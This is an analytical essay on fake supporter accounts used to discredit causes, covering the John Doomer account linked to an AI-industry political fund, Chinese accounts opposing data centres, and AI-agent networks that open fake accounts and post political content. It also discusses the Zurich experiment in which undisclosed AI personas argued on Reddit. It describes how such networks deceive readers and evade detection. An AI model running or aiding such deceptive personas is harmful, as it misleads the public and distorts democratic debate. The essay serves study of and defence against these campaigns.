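The account's operators could call it parody, and its name partly supports that. A person who feared AI might ruefully call himself a doomer, but "John Doomer" sounds like a character in a sketch. The rifle post is harder to recognise as mockery, because an outsider would see only a picture of a gun and a slogan that some real gun owners use.

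That post predates the attack, so its purpose could not have been to exploit it. More likely, the operators thought a violent critic made a good caricature, and the attack then made the caricature look like evidence. Lorenz and Johnston point out that figures associated with Leading the Future, the political fund to which Build American AI belongs, blamed such language for the attack. If Lorenz and Johnston are right about who was behind the account, people on the industry's side were writing some of the language that others on that side condemned.

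### How firm the link is

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it stays independent of candidates. Build American AI is its nonprofit offshoot. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign supporting federal AI rules instead of state ones. Unlike the super PAC, the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* explains.

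The published descriptions of the link differ in strength. Obsolete writes that Lorenz and Johnston connected the two accounts to Build American AI. The headline of the Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says the super PAC is paying for the accounts, but the text describes them only as "tied to people connected to" Leading the Future. A freelance contractor with a grudge against doomers would fit the description in the text but not necessarily the one in the headline.

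The accounts had small followings, so the people who spread their content are evidence of who started them. According to the Tech Oversight Project, the content was spread almost entirely by affiliates of Leading the Future, including Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. If an obscure account's audience consists largely of one organisation's friends, somebody they know probably started it. Bellingcat reasoned similarly about the Azov video, arguing that a stranger could hardly have found it so quickly. This evidence is only circumstantial, because people share jokes about their opponents without asking who wrote them. That innocent explanation fits "Doomers are dumb" better than John Doomer, since an industry supporter would enjoy sharing mockery of critics.

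Leading the Future reportedly confirmed in early June that a vendor had run the accounts. If so, the remaining question is whether anyone at the super PAC or the nonprofit asked for a violent impostor, or knew they had paid for one.

Leading the Future had blamed a vendor before. In April, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) examined Acutus, an anonymous news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. Johnston ran its 94 articles through an AI detector, which classed only three as written by humans. A reporter called Michael Chen, who emailed another industry critic to ask for an interview, appeared to be software. Johnston traced the site to a public relations firm whose clients included Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. These links are plausible, but a shared client does not show who paid for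 the site, and Johnston said only that the conclusion "may be" true. Leading the Future then said that one of its third-party vendors seemed to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

Acutus posed as a neutral newspaper rather than a supporter, but it did look for weak men, the real but embarrassing supporters whom Scott Alexander described. When John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks, Acutus contacted clients of his unrelated video business and asked whether they would keep working with him. It also reported that an adviser to his nonprofit "did not denounce the calls for violence". Sherman was a real person whom critics could fairly ask about his remark, whereas John Doomer gave them the same sort of material without anyone having to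 mean it.

A vendor could plausibly have acted alone. Contractors who sell online influence have to show results, and their clients may prefer not to ask how they get them. Two of the people who financed or channelled money to the 2017 Alabama projects also said they had not known about the deception. Such arrangements make intent hard to prove, whether the client was careless or wanted deniability.

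Most people who have written about the link have a stake in it. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies. Johnston's group campaigns against some of the industry's conduct, and he writes that the same political machine had earlier targeted him through an anonymous account with AI-generated tweets. Lorenz reported in *WIRED* in May that Build American AI's campaign had offered her money to warn her followers about Chinese AI. These interests are a reason to check their inferences carefully, but not to doubt that the posts exist. Leading the Future and OpenAI have at least as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion.

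Johnston also documented bots with the profiles of young women, several apparently called Melanie, that boosted posts by organisations backed by Leading the Future. This suggests that the organisations bought the bots, but such evidence can easily mislead. People similarly inferred that Roy Moore had bought his Russian followers, and nobody has established who did.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI denies any part in this. A spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the super PAC $25 million, but said on 28 May that the money came from him and his wife personally, according to Gizmodo. In June the company added that it does not direct Leading the Future's activities or have "visibility into their operations".

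There is good evidence that some of OpenAI's leaders helped to create the super PAC. Transformer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among several people who advised on setting it up, and that people in AI policy believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Lehane has said he is not involved in its daily operations. None of this is evidence that OpenAI knew about John Doomer, let alone commissioned the persona. If Kwon did share posts from the network, he may not have known who wrote them.

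OpenAI asks people to distinguish it from the super PAC, but many in Washington don't. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, who wrote that congressional offices say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants. This is the third step of the chain applied to the industry. Officials take the super PAC as typical of the company because the super PAC's money comes partly from the company's president, which is a better reason than a neighbour has for judging a bicycle lane by one rude cyclist.

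The anonymous network's posts included memes that mocked the industry's critics with pictures of people with Down syndrome. An undecided reader who saw one could easily have thought worse of the AI industry, so "Doomers are dumb" may have been the more damaging of the two accounts, and it would have hurt its own side. The Tech Oversight Project immediately responded to the memes by suggesting that candidates who took the super PAC's support should have to explain why they were comfortable with a group that used such pictures. In the bicycle lane example, the campaign benefited because the local paper caught the shopkeeper. Something similar may have happened here, although the Tech Oversight Project's claim that voters increasingly see the industry's political money as a liability comes from a campaigner describing her opponents.

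John Doomer probably changed very few minds. Hardly anybody followed him, and news of the attack on Altman's home reached far more people than his posts could have. By April 2026, Americans who wanted to use violence to discredit critics of AI could cite an actual attack, and a stranger's picture of a rifle added little to that.

### Accounts from China that opposed data centres

AI companies need data centres, and in 2026 many Americans did not want one nearby. OpenAI reported in June that accounts of Chinese origin had been posting against them. In August, X said that about 200 accounts in a farm of 200,000 had posted on the subject. (An account farm is a large stock of accounts under common control.)

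Two hundred accounts are 0.1% of that farm, so data centres were a minor subject for it, about as minor as vaccines were for the Internet Research Agency. "Chinese origin" also does not establish who directed the accounts. A government may have, but account farms also work for paying customers, and some post on popular subjects to make their accounts look genuine.

There are still good reasons to worry about the fake accounts. China and the United States compete over computing power, so the Chinese government would gain if American towns refused data centres. A resident who reads a complaint about a planned site from an apparent neighbour is entitled to know if the writer lives in another country and pays no local electricity bill. The companies can also count only the accounts they catch. Whoever controls the farm could presumably have used thousands more of its accounts to post on the subject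 in the week before a local vote, leaving little time to find them.

None of this shows that the opposition was fake. In June, Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, voted on a permanent ban on data centres. The Tech Oversight Project, which sides with the opponents, reports that 86% voted in favour, a figure anyone can check against the vote count. The foreign accounts couldn't vote, so they could have decided the result only by persuading at least 36% of everyone who voted. That seems unlikely for 200 accounts that were writing about the whole country. The governor of Illinois also suspended new applications for data centre tax incentives, and polling by the news site Heatmap found that support for data centres had fallen sharply among voters of all political persuasions.

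Foreign influence isn't needed to explain why people oppose data centres. Opponents complain about the electricity and water the centres use, the disruption, and the public subsidies. Residents can check most of these complaints themselves, and Chinese approval of the complaints wouldn't make them false.

### Using the fakes against real people

Commentators nevertheless used the Chinese accounts to dismiss real opponents. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 Americans had each posted once against data centres and the 200 fake accounts had each posted 20 times, the fakes would have written 4,000 of 104,000 posts, just under 4%. Someone who replied "Chinese bot" to a randomly chosen post would be wrong about 96 times in 100. If the companies had missed nine equally active fakes for every one they caught, the fakes would have written 40,000 of 140,000 posts, or 29%, and the reply would still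 be wrong about 71 times in 100.

Discovering fakes matters when an argument rests on the number of supporters. If campaigners tell a council that 5,000 people have signed an online petition, and 2,000 of the signatures come from an account farm, the council should subtract those 2,000 but has no reason to subtract the rest. If the campaigners argue instead that the site will need a new substation, the fake signatures are irrelevant.

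OpenAI is well placed to notice when a network uses its models to write posts, and the public benefits when it reports this. It also depends on new data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. That is no reason to think it made anything up, but people can use a true finding to support a conclusion it doesn't justify. Since readers know about its interest, a company in this position would be wise to give the number of accounts and the size of their audience as prominently as the accounts' nationality.

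The accusation also fitted a message that the industry's allies were already paying to spread. Lorenz's May article described offers of $5,000 per TikTok video to promote Build American AI's warnings about China. An employee of the marketing agency told her the aim was to present China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans. The offers came before OpenAI's June findings, and they don't show that Build American AI was involved in dismissing opponents of data centres. Still, someone who has watched a few of those videos will more easily believe that their neighbours' campaign against a data centre is a Chinese plot.

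Critics of AI who have nothing to do with data centres have met the same suspicion. Obsolete reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the newsletter, his message got more than 100 million views on X in a day and prompted conspiracy theories. The newsletter jokes that if an astroturf campaign could do that, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a fair point about persuasion, but view counts alone prove little, since automated accounts can inflate them. Coxon's giving up a job and speaking under his own name is better evidence that he was genuine.

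Such suspicions have some basis. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles that largely favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment, and one that did named Build American AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, so it too is a party to the dispute. Still, anyone who has read about Acutus, John Doomer and these influencers has good reason to doubt strangers who post about AI, but no quick way to tell which ones deserve doubt.

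### Two ways to discredit a cause

John Doomer, like Dry Alabama, could be effective only while people believed he was real, whereas the Chinese accounts, like Roy Moore's Russian followers, became useful to the other side only after they were exposed.

People can use exposed fakes against a cause without lying. Instead of inventing a cyclist, the shopkeeper could wait for the local paper to report that 50 foreign accounts had praised the bicycle lane, then read the article aloud at the council meeting. Everything he read would be true, but he could leave his listeners to infer, falsely, that the lane's supporters in the room were no more real than the 50 accounts. No newspaper could expose him afterwards, because he would have done nothing secret.

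As in Alabama, exposing fake supporters makes a cause look as if it has few real ones. A councillor seeking re-election may care more about this apparent lack of support than about a rude cyclist, since he can safely ignore a campaign with no voters behind it.

No known study has measured a change in opinion caused by either John Doomer or the exposure of the Chinese accounts. The fall in support for data centres doesn't help measure the effect of the exposure, because Heatmap's polling came out by early June, before X's statement and probably before most people had heard of any Chinese accounts. To test the effect of exposed fakes, a researcher could tell some residents that foreign accounts had joined a local campaign, tell others nothing, and then ask both groups whether they supported the campaign and how many of their neighbours they thought did.

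Since John Doomer was exposed, critics of AI can also blame the industry for any violent account, much as other campaigners could blame Russian trolls. If they assume that every violent supporter is an impostor, they will be slow to notice real ones. Nothing suggests that the man accused of attacking Altman's home was a plant, and the alleged threats that led OpenAI to lock its offices concerned a co-founder of a real protest group.

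Campaigners can rebut a claim that they are fake more easily than they can disown an impostor. If the shopkeeper says that the lane's supporters are bots, a hundred of them can come to the council meeting and give their addresses. They can't as easily show that the cyclist who insulted the disabled man was an impostor, because a real supporter might also have missed the meeting.

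## What AI adds: the cost, reach and detection of large account networks

The shopkeeper ran one account and wrote every insult himself. With a language model and a supply of accounts, he could run a thousand fake rude cyclists. They would do a thousand times as much harm only if each one reached new readers. Published figures on recent networks suggest that readers are much harder to get than accounts.

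### Cheap accounts

Most platforms check that a new account has a real phone behind it by texting a code. Vendors openly sell these codes for fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracked the prices for a year across more than 500 platforms. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial." The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of a code as $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply.

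A thousand American verification codes would cost $260, but only 21% of the researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts with codes from one big seller succeeded. At that rate, a thousand working accounts would cost about $1,240, a little over 1% of what Dry Alabama spent in 2017. But a code only opens an account with no followers, and about 80% of Dry Alabama's money went on advertisements, which put its page in front of voters.

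Text has also become cheap to produce. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to other people's posts during the 2024 American election campaign. The accounts wrote more than 130,000 posts, or about 190 each. They posed as conservatives and mostly praised Republican candidates, using replies about sport as camouflage. Linvill and Warren, who study online influence at Clemson University, thought the network was too elaborate for a lone hobbyist but probably not the work of a foreign government. They also thought it cost much less to run than the human troll farms of 2016.

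By 2026 some operators had also automated the opening of accounts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), an article in *The New York Times*, reported that operators had released hundreds of AI agents, programs that use other software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. American officials and security researchers traced the campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and to two private companies in Israel.

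One of the companies was IntelEye, according to the fuller text republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Its agents created thousands of accounts that joined discussions of Israel's coming election, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek called the campaign a safety experiment and admitted that the company should have told the platforms about it, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). A reader who saw only the accounts praising Netanyahu could not have known that they were part of an experiment or that the same company ran accounts opposing him.

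Cheaper accounts have not clearly led to more of them. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks influence operations, counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts on X for each of China and Russia throughout 2024 to 2026. The number of posts from these accounts fell by half. The company concluded that few operators were using AI agents to open accounts and that most were reusing old ones. It may have missed many accounts, since X reported a Chinese farm of 200,000 in August 2026. Still, the campaigns in the *Times* look more like early experiments than normal practice, and the officials who described them called them crude.

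As far as has been reported, nearly all of these accounts were astroturfing. None of the published descriptions mentions accounts meant to disgrace the side they praised. But generating insults costs no more than generating compliments, so the prices would be about the same for a network of fake obnoxious supporters.

### Where the readers were

By mid-September 2024, the Clemson network's 130,000 posts had received 2,453 reposts, or one for every 53 posts, and 3,131 likes. A typical post got several dozen views. The accounts averaged 24 followers, most of whom seemed to be fake too.

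An Iranian network with one-twentieth as many accounts as the Clemson network had a far larger following. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts in August 2026. Their operators posed as ordinary Americans and shared memes against the Republican Party. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to a summary of Meta's findings by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement (2026). This is probably the Iranian campaign described in the *Times*, which had nearly 80,000 followers and used the same kind of characters. Each Instagram account had at least 2,500 followers on average, about a hundred times as many as a Clemson account.

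Anyone can buy followers, and followers don't necessarily read an account's posts. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views of a post, so even a low view count in a takedown report may overstate how many people saw the posts.

Most other networks in recent takedown reports had small audiences. In 2025 Meta removed networks from China, Iran and Romania before they had built meaningful audiences, according to The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania*. Meta reported the same of an operation in Poland and Belarus later that year. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a sham research institute with a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that typical posts got few views, though the operation's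 Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI placed this operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 to compare how far influence operations spread. Roughly, the six categories are:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays within one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several platforms, or breaks out of its first community on one platform |
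| Three | It breaks out to real audiences on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up |
| Five | Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

The scale mainly covers the first step of the chain. An operation can reach Category Five without changing anyone's mind.

Some 2010s hoaxes rank higher on this scale than the networks with hundreds of AI accounts. #EndFathersDay, with just over 200 suspected fakes, belongs in Category Four because newspapers and Fox News reported it as real. The single account @ANTIFA_US, which had a few hundred followers, belongs at least in Category Five because Donald Trump Jr. cited it. Opponents of feminism and antifa had a reason to share these posts, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to repost a stranger's mild praise of a senator. The low engagement of astroturfing networks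 may therefore understate what a network of fake supporters could achieve. But almost nobody responded to the contemptuous #VaccinateUS tweets, which were just as provocative.

Takedown reports may also understate how far such networks can spread. A network that a platform finds early has a small audience partly because the platform stopped it, and an undiscovered network might have a large one. Platforms also like to report that they acted in time. But a larger audience includes more people who might notice something odd, so a network with a very large audience would have trouble staying hidden for long.

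### The case for worrying about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that past failures are a poor guide to what AI swarms could do. They accept that the Russian campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions, but point out that people ran it by hand, which limited how fast it could post and learn from its mistakes. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt as people respond, need little supervision and can work across platforms. The Clemson accounts were much simpler and never answered replies.

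The paper warns mainly of "synthetic consensus", in which many apparently independent voices make an opinion look more popular than it is. People partly take their views from those around them, so they may come to share an opinion that only machines have expressed. Schroeder and colleagues say that whether this and their other warnings come true depends on how platforms and governments act.

Schroeder and colleagues do not discuss fake supporters, but their argument applies most naturally to the third step of the chain. If a neighbour meets forty rude cyclists over several months, each with a job, a street and a history of posts about other things, she has what looks like good evidence about cyclists. The paper also expects swarms to harass politicians, journalists and academics. If the harassers claimed to act for a cause, their victims and anyone watching might well blame the cause.

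A swarm could also test many kinds of fake cyclist and keep the ones that get a response. This would help the operator less than it seems, because the swarm can measure replies and shares but not whether silent readers have turned against the bicycle lane. It might keep the cyclists who start the longest arguments, and those arguments could win the lane new supporters.

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers supports the claim that AI characters can pass as people. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts wrote more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and in a draft paper the researchers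 reported that their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Many members were angry at being experimented on without their consent, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The Zurich experiment is good evidence for the second step of the chain, since people argued for months with invented characters. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps. The AI accounts won people over with tailored arguments, whereas a fake supporter has to repel them. People in that forum had also asked to be persuaded and read the replies closely, unlike most people who see a stranger's reply under a senator's post.

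### More hostility in real feeds

Most of the experiments described earlier showed people a few messages in one sitting. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed what people saw on X for a week, which is closer to what a large network would do.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. In one experiment it moved such posts far down the feeds of randomly chosen participants. In the other it added more of them. Before and after, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100. The effects, compared with people whose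 feeds stayed the same, appear in the 2024 preprint of the study:

| Change to the feed | Average change in posts | Effect on warmth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 85 a day moved | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | 11 a day added | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

These are small changes, and the ranges nearly include zero, but the changes are still impressive for one week. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Added posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

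The experiment in the second row suggests that a fake supporter's hostility can backfire. The added posts matched each reader's own political leanings, so Democrats saw more hostile posts from their own side and then felt colder towards Republicans, which is at least partly what a sincere partisan would want. Similarly, residents who like cycling might think worse of drivers after reading a fake cyclist's contemptuous posts about them. The researchers did not ask about support for any policy, and feelings about a party change more easily than opinions about a law, so 2.5 points is a generous estimate of how much a week of fake cyclists' posts could change support for a bicycle lane.

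Reproducing this effect would also take a large number of posts. About 11 posts a day for seven days is about 76 posts per person, so showing that many to a million people would take 76 million views. At 40 views a post, a network would have to write 1.9 million posts in a week, nearly 15 times as many as the Clemson network wrote in the whole period Linvill and Warren studied. The extension could put posts directly into people's feeds, but a network has to rely on other users or the platform's ranking system to get them there.

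### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a state with 5 million adults is about to vote on whether to fund bicycle lanes. An opponent runs 700 accounts posing as cyclists, which write 130,000 posts, roughly the output of the Clemson network. In the low case, each post gets 40 views, for a total of 5.2 million. A few heavy users usually see most such posts, so assume these views come from 100,000 people who see about 50 posts each. In the high case, a television programme shows some of the posts and a million people see them.

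All the percentages below are invented.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. See the posts | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2. Believe that real cyclists wrote them | 40%, or 40,000 | 70%, or 700,000 |
| 3. Think the writers typical | 20%, or 8,000 | 50%, or 350,000 |
| 4. Switch from supporting the lanes to opposing them | 5%, or 400 | 10%, or 35,000 |
| 5. Come round to the lanes because of the affair (0.5% of those who saw the posts) | 500 | 5,000 |
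| Net change in supporters | +100 | −30,000 |

The third and fourth steps together are consistent with the experiments on rude speakers. In the high case, 5% of believers switch sides. If each went from full support to full opposition, average support among believers would fall by five points out of 100, as it did among partisans who read their own side's rude television host. In the low case, it would fall by one point, close to the result for the invented candidate John Bauer.

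The 30,000 lost supporters are 0.6% of the state's adults. If half of all adults vote, and the people who switched are as likely to vote as anyone else, 15,000 votes move from yes to no. That changes the margin by 30,000 votes out of 2.5 million, or 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to decide a very close vote. In the low case, the opponent slightly increases support for the lanes.

Before the fifth step, the high case produces about 88 times as many lost supporters as the low case. Reach accounts for a factor of 10, typicality for 2.5, the share who switch for 2 and belief for 1.75. So the number of people who see the posts has the most influence on the size of the effect, but it does not determine the direction. In the low case, 0.4% of the people who see the posts stop supporting the lanes and 0.5% start supporting them. If a million people had seen the posts, with the same reactions,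 the lanes would have gained a net 1,000 supporters instead of 100.

Adding accounts changes little. Suppose the opponent in the low case doubles his network to 1,400. If the new accounts reply in the same threads as the old ones, the same 100,000 people see about 100 posts each instead of 50. If the new accounts reach another 100,000 readers who react the same way, the lanes gain 200 supporters instead of 100. More accounts could help the opponent by making rudeness look typical. If doubling the network raised the share of readers who think it is typical from 20% to 40%, 800 people would switch, and the lanes would lose 300 supporters overall, out of 5 million adults. In the high case, the television programme would show a handful of posts whether the opponent had ten accounts or a thousand.

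Each additional account also raises the chance of getting caught. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake that reveals the whole network, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%; with 700, it is 97%. The true figures would differ because real accounts in one network tend to share faults, but a shared fault also makes the other accounts easier to find once someone has found the first. Linvill and Warren learned a good deal about the network they studied from accounts that announced in their replies that they were AI language models.

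If the fake accounts were exposed before the vote and 3% of the million people who saw the posts switched to supporting the lanes in disgust, that would wipe out the loss in the high case. But exposure would hurt the cycling campaign again if people assumed that it had created the accounts, as many assumed that Roy Moore had bought his Russian followers.

### Removing rude posts and finding fake cyclists

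A platform could respond to the fake cyclists by deleting insults or by looking for the people behind the accounts, and the two measures would affect different people. Deleting insults hides them from readers, whoever wrote them, and needs no investigation. But it also removes posts by real cyclists who have lost their tempers, and perhaps by the woman with the disabled father if she answers in kind, while the fake cyclists' polite posts about their weekends stay up. People disagree about what counts as rude, so moderators would have to make many doubtful decisions, each affecting someone's ability to take part in a public argument.

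Moving hostile posts down the feed is a milder version of the same measure. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the number of hostile posts people saw by 91% and made people feel slightly warmer toward the other party, without significantly changing how much they used X. It would work against a single shopkeeper as well as against a network. But readers who had already seen the insults would still believe that a cyclist wrote them.

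Only identifying the fakes can correct that belief. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for accounts whose activity is too closely coordinated to be a coincidence, and avoid judging what the posts say. This approach suits the problem because a fake cyclist can write exactly the same insult as a real one. However, it cannot catch someone who works alone, and it can wrongly flag real campaigners as a network, since they also post at the same time after a council meeting.

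Evidence of coordination also doesn't show what the operator wants. If a platform finds that one person runs forty accounts posing as rude cyclists, that person may be an opponent of the bicycle lane or a supporter with poor judgement. If the platform announces only that it has removed "a network of fake accounts supporting the bicycle lane", most readers will assume that the campaign for the lane cheated. The platform should also publish any evidence it has about the operator or, if it has none, say that the network may have come from either side.

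Platforms have mixed motives for detecting fake accounts because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, these accounts inflate the activity figures from which platforms earn money. Shafiqah Hudson suspected this when Twitter ignored her reports in 2014. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to require continuous detection with public audits, but warn that governments could use such rules to punish platforms selectively.

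### Making accounts dearer and naming who pays

Since each account needs a phone number, governments can make fake accounts more expensive by restricting the supply of numbers. In April 2025, Britain banned SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that produce verification codes in bulk. If American codes cost as much as Japanese ones, a thousand would cost $4,930 instead of $260. That might deter a prankster, or someone who has to keep replacing banned accounts, but $4,930 is only about 5% of Dry Alabama's budget. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would do more to prevent fakes, but as Schroeder and colleagues point out, it would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous, and exclude people without documents.

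Disclosing who paid for an advertisement is better suited to countering fake supporters than most other propaganda, because fake supporters' message depends on who seems to be speaking. An advertisement that praises a policy can still persuade people who know its sponsor, but Dry Alabama's advertisements would have been pointless if they had been labeled "paid for by opponents of Roy Moore". Meta says it put "paid for by" labels on more than 810,000 advertisements in the second half of 2025.

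However, such labels apply to advertisements, not to a fake cyclist's reply under a news story. They can also name an organisation that readers don't recognise, or one that can keep its donors secret, such as Build American AI. Disclosure rules would also have to cover the contractors that campaigns hire, since a vendor reportedly ran the John Doomer account.

### Warning readers

If platforms can't remove the fakes in time, someone could warn readers to expect them. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) tested warnings against astroturfing in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*. They showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments on three issues, after some had read one of three kinds of warning. The comments changed people's opinions and made them less certain, even among those who had been warned. The only warnings that helped were those that rebutted the specific arguments in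 the comments, and their effect did not last.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect voters with a single media literacy lesson. It doesn't apply directly to fake supporters, because the comments tried to win people over to the position they expressed. An insult also contains no argument to rebut in advance. The nearest equivalent would be a specific warning, such as a notice that several new accounts are posing as members of the town's cycling campaign, with a link to the campaign's real page. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a warning would protect support for a policy. The experiments on AI-generated videos suggest that it would remove only part of the effect.

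A vague warning that "many accounts are fake" gives people a reason to dismiss anyone they disagree with. In the experiments on videos, a general warning also made viewers doubt a genuine recording.

### When the suspect is real

False accusations arise partly because real people far outnumber fakes. Suppose 100,000 real people and 1,000 fakes post about the bicycle lanes, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 2% of the real people. It flags 900 fakes and 2,000 real people, so 69% of the flagged accounts are genuine. A platform that uses the list to choose accounts for closer investigation will do little harm. If it suspends everyone on the list, or labels them as probable bots, it will silence or discredit more than twice as many real people as fakes.

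Schroeder and colleagues propose optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, but they recognise that swarms could report genuine opponents to get them flagged. They also expect people to discredit each other with false accusations of being a bot. Ordinary users make such accusations without a detector, because of a new account, an odd phrase or an unpopular opinion. People who are new to a platform or write in a second language are easy targets. The Black women whom strangers suspected after #EndFathersDay, and the Americans dismissed as Chinese bots for opposing data centres, had done nothing wrong, but they had to spend time proving they were real or leave the argument.

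A cause that is worried about fake supporters has its own reasons to be careful about accusing people of being fake. If the cycling campaign says the man who insulted the disabled father is a plant, and he turns out to be a retired teacher who really does want the lane, the campaign has falsely accused a supporter and looks as if it was making excuses. It can instead say that nobody should speak to people like that, that the man doesn't represent the campaign, and that it doesn't know who he is. That answer is honest whoever wrote the post, and the campaign can give it the same afternoon, without waiting for a platform to investigate.
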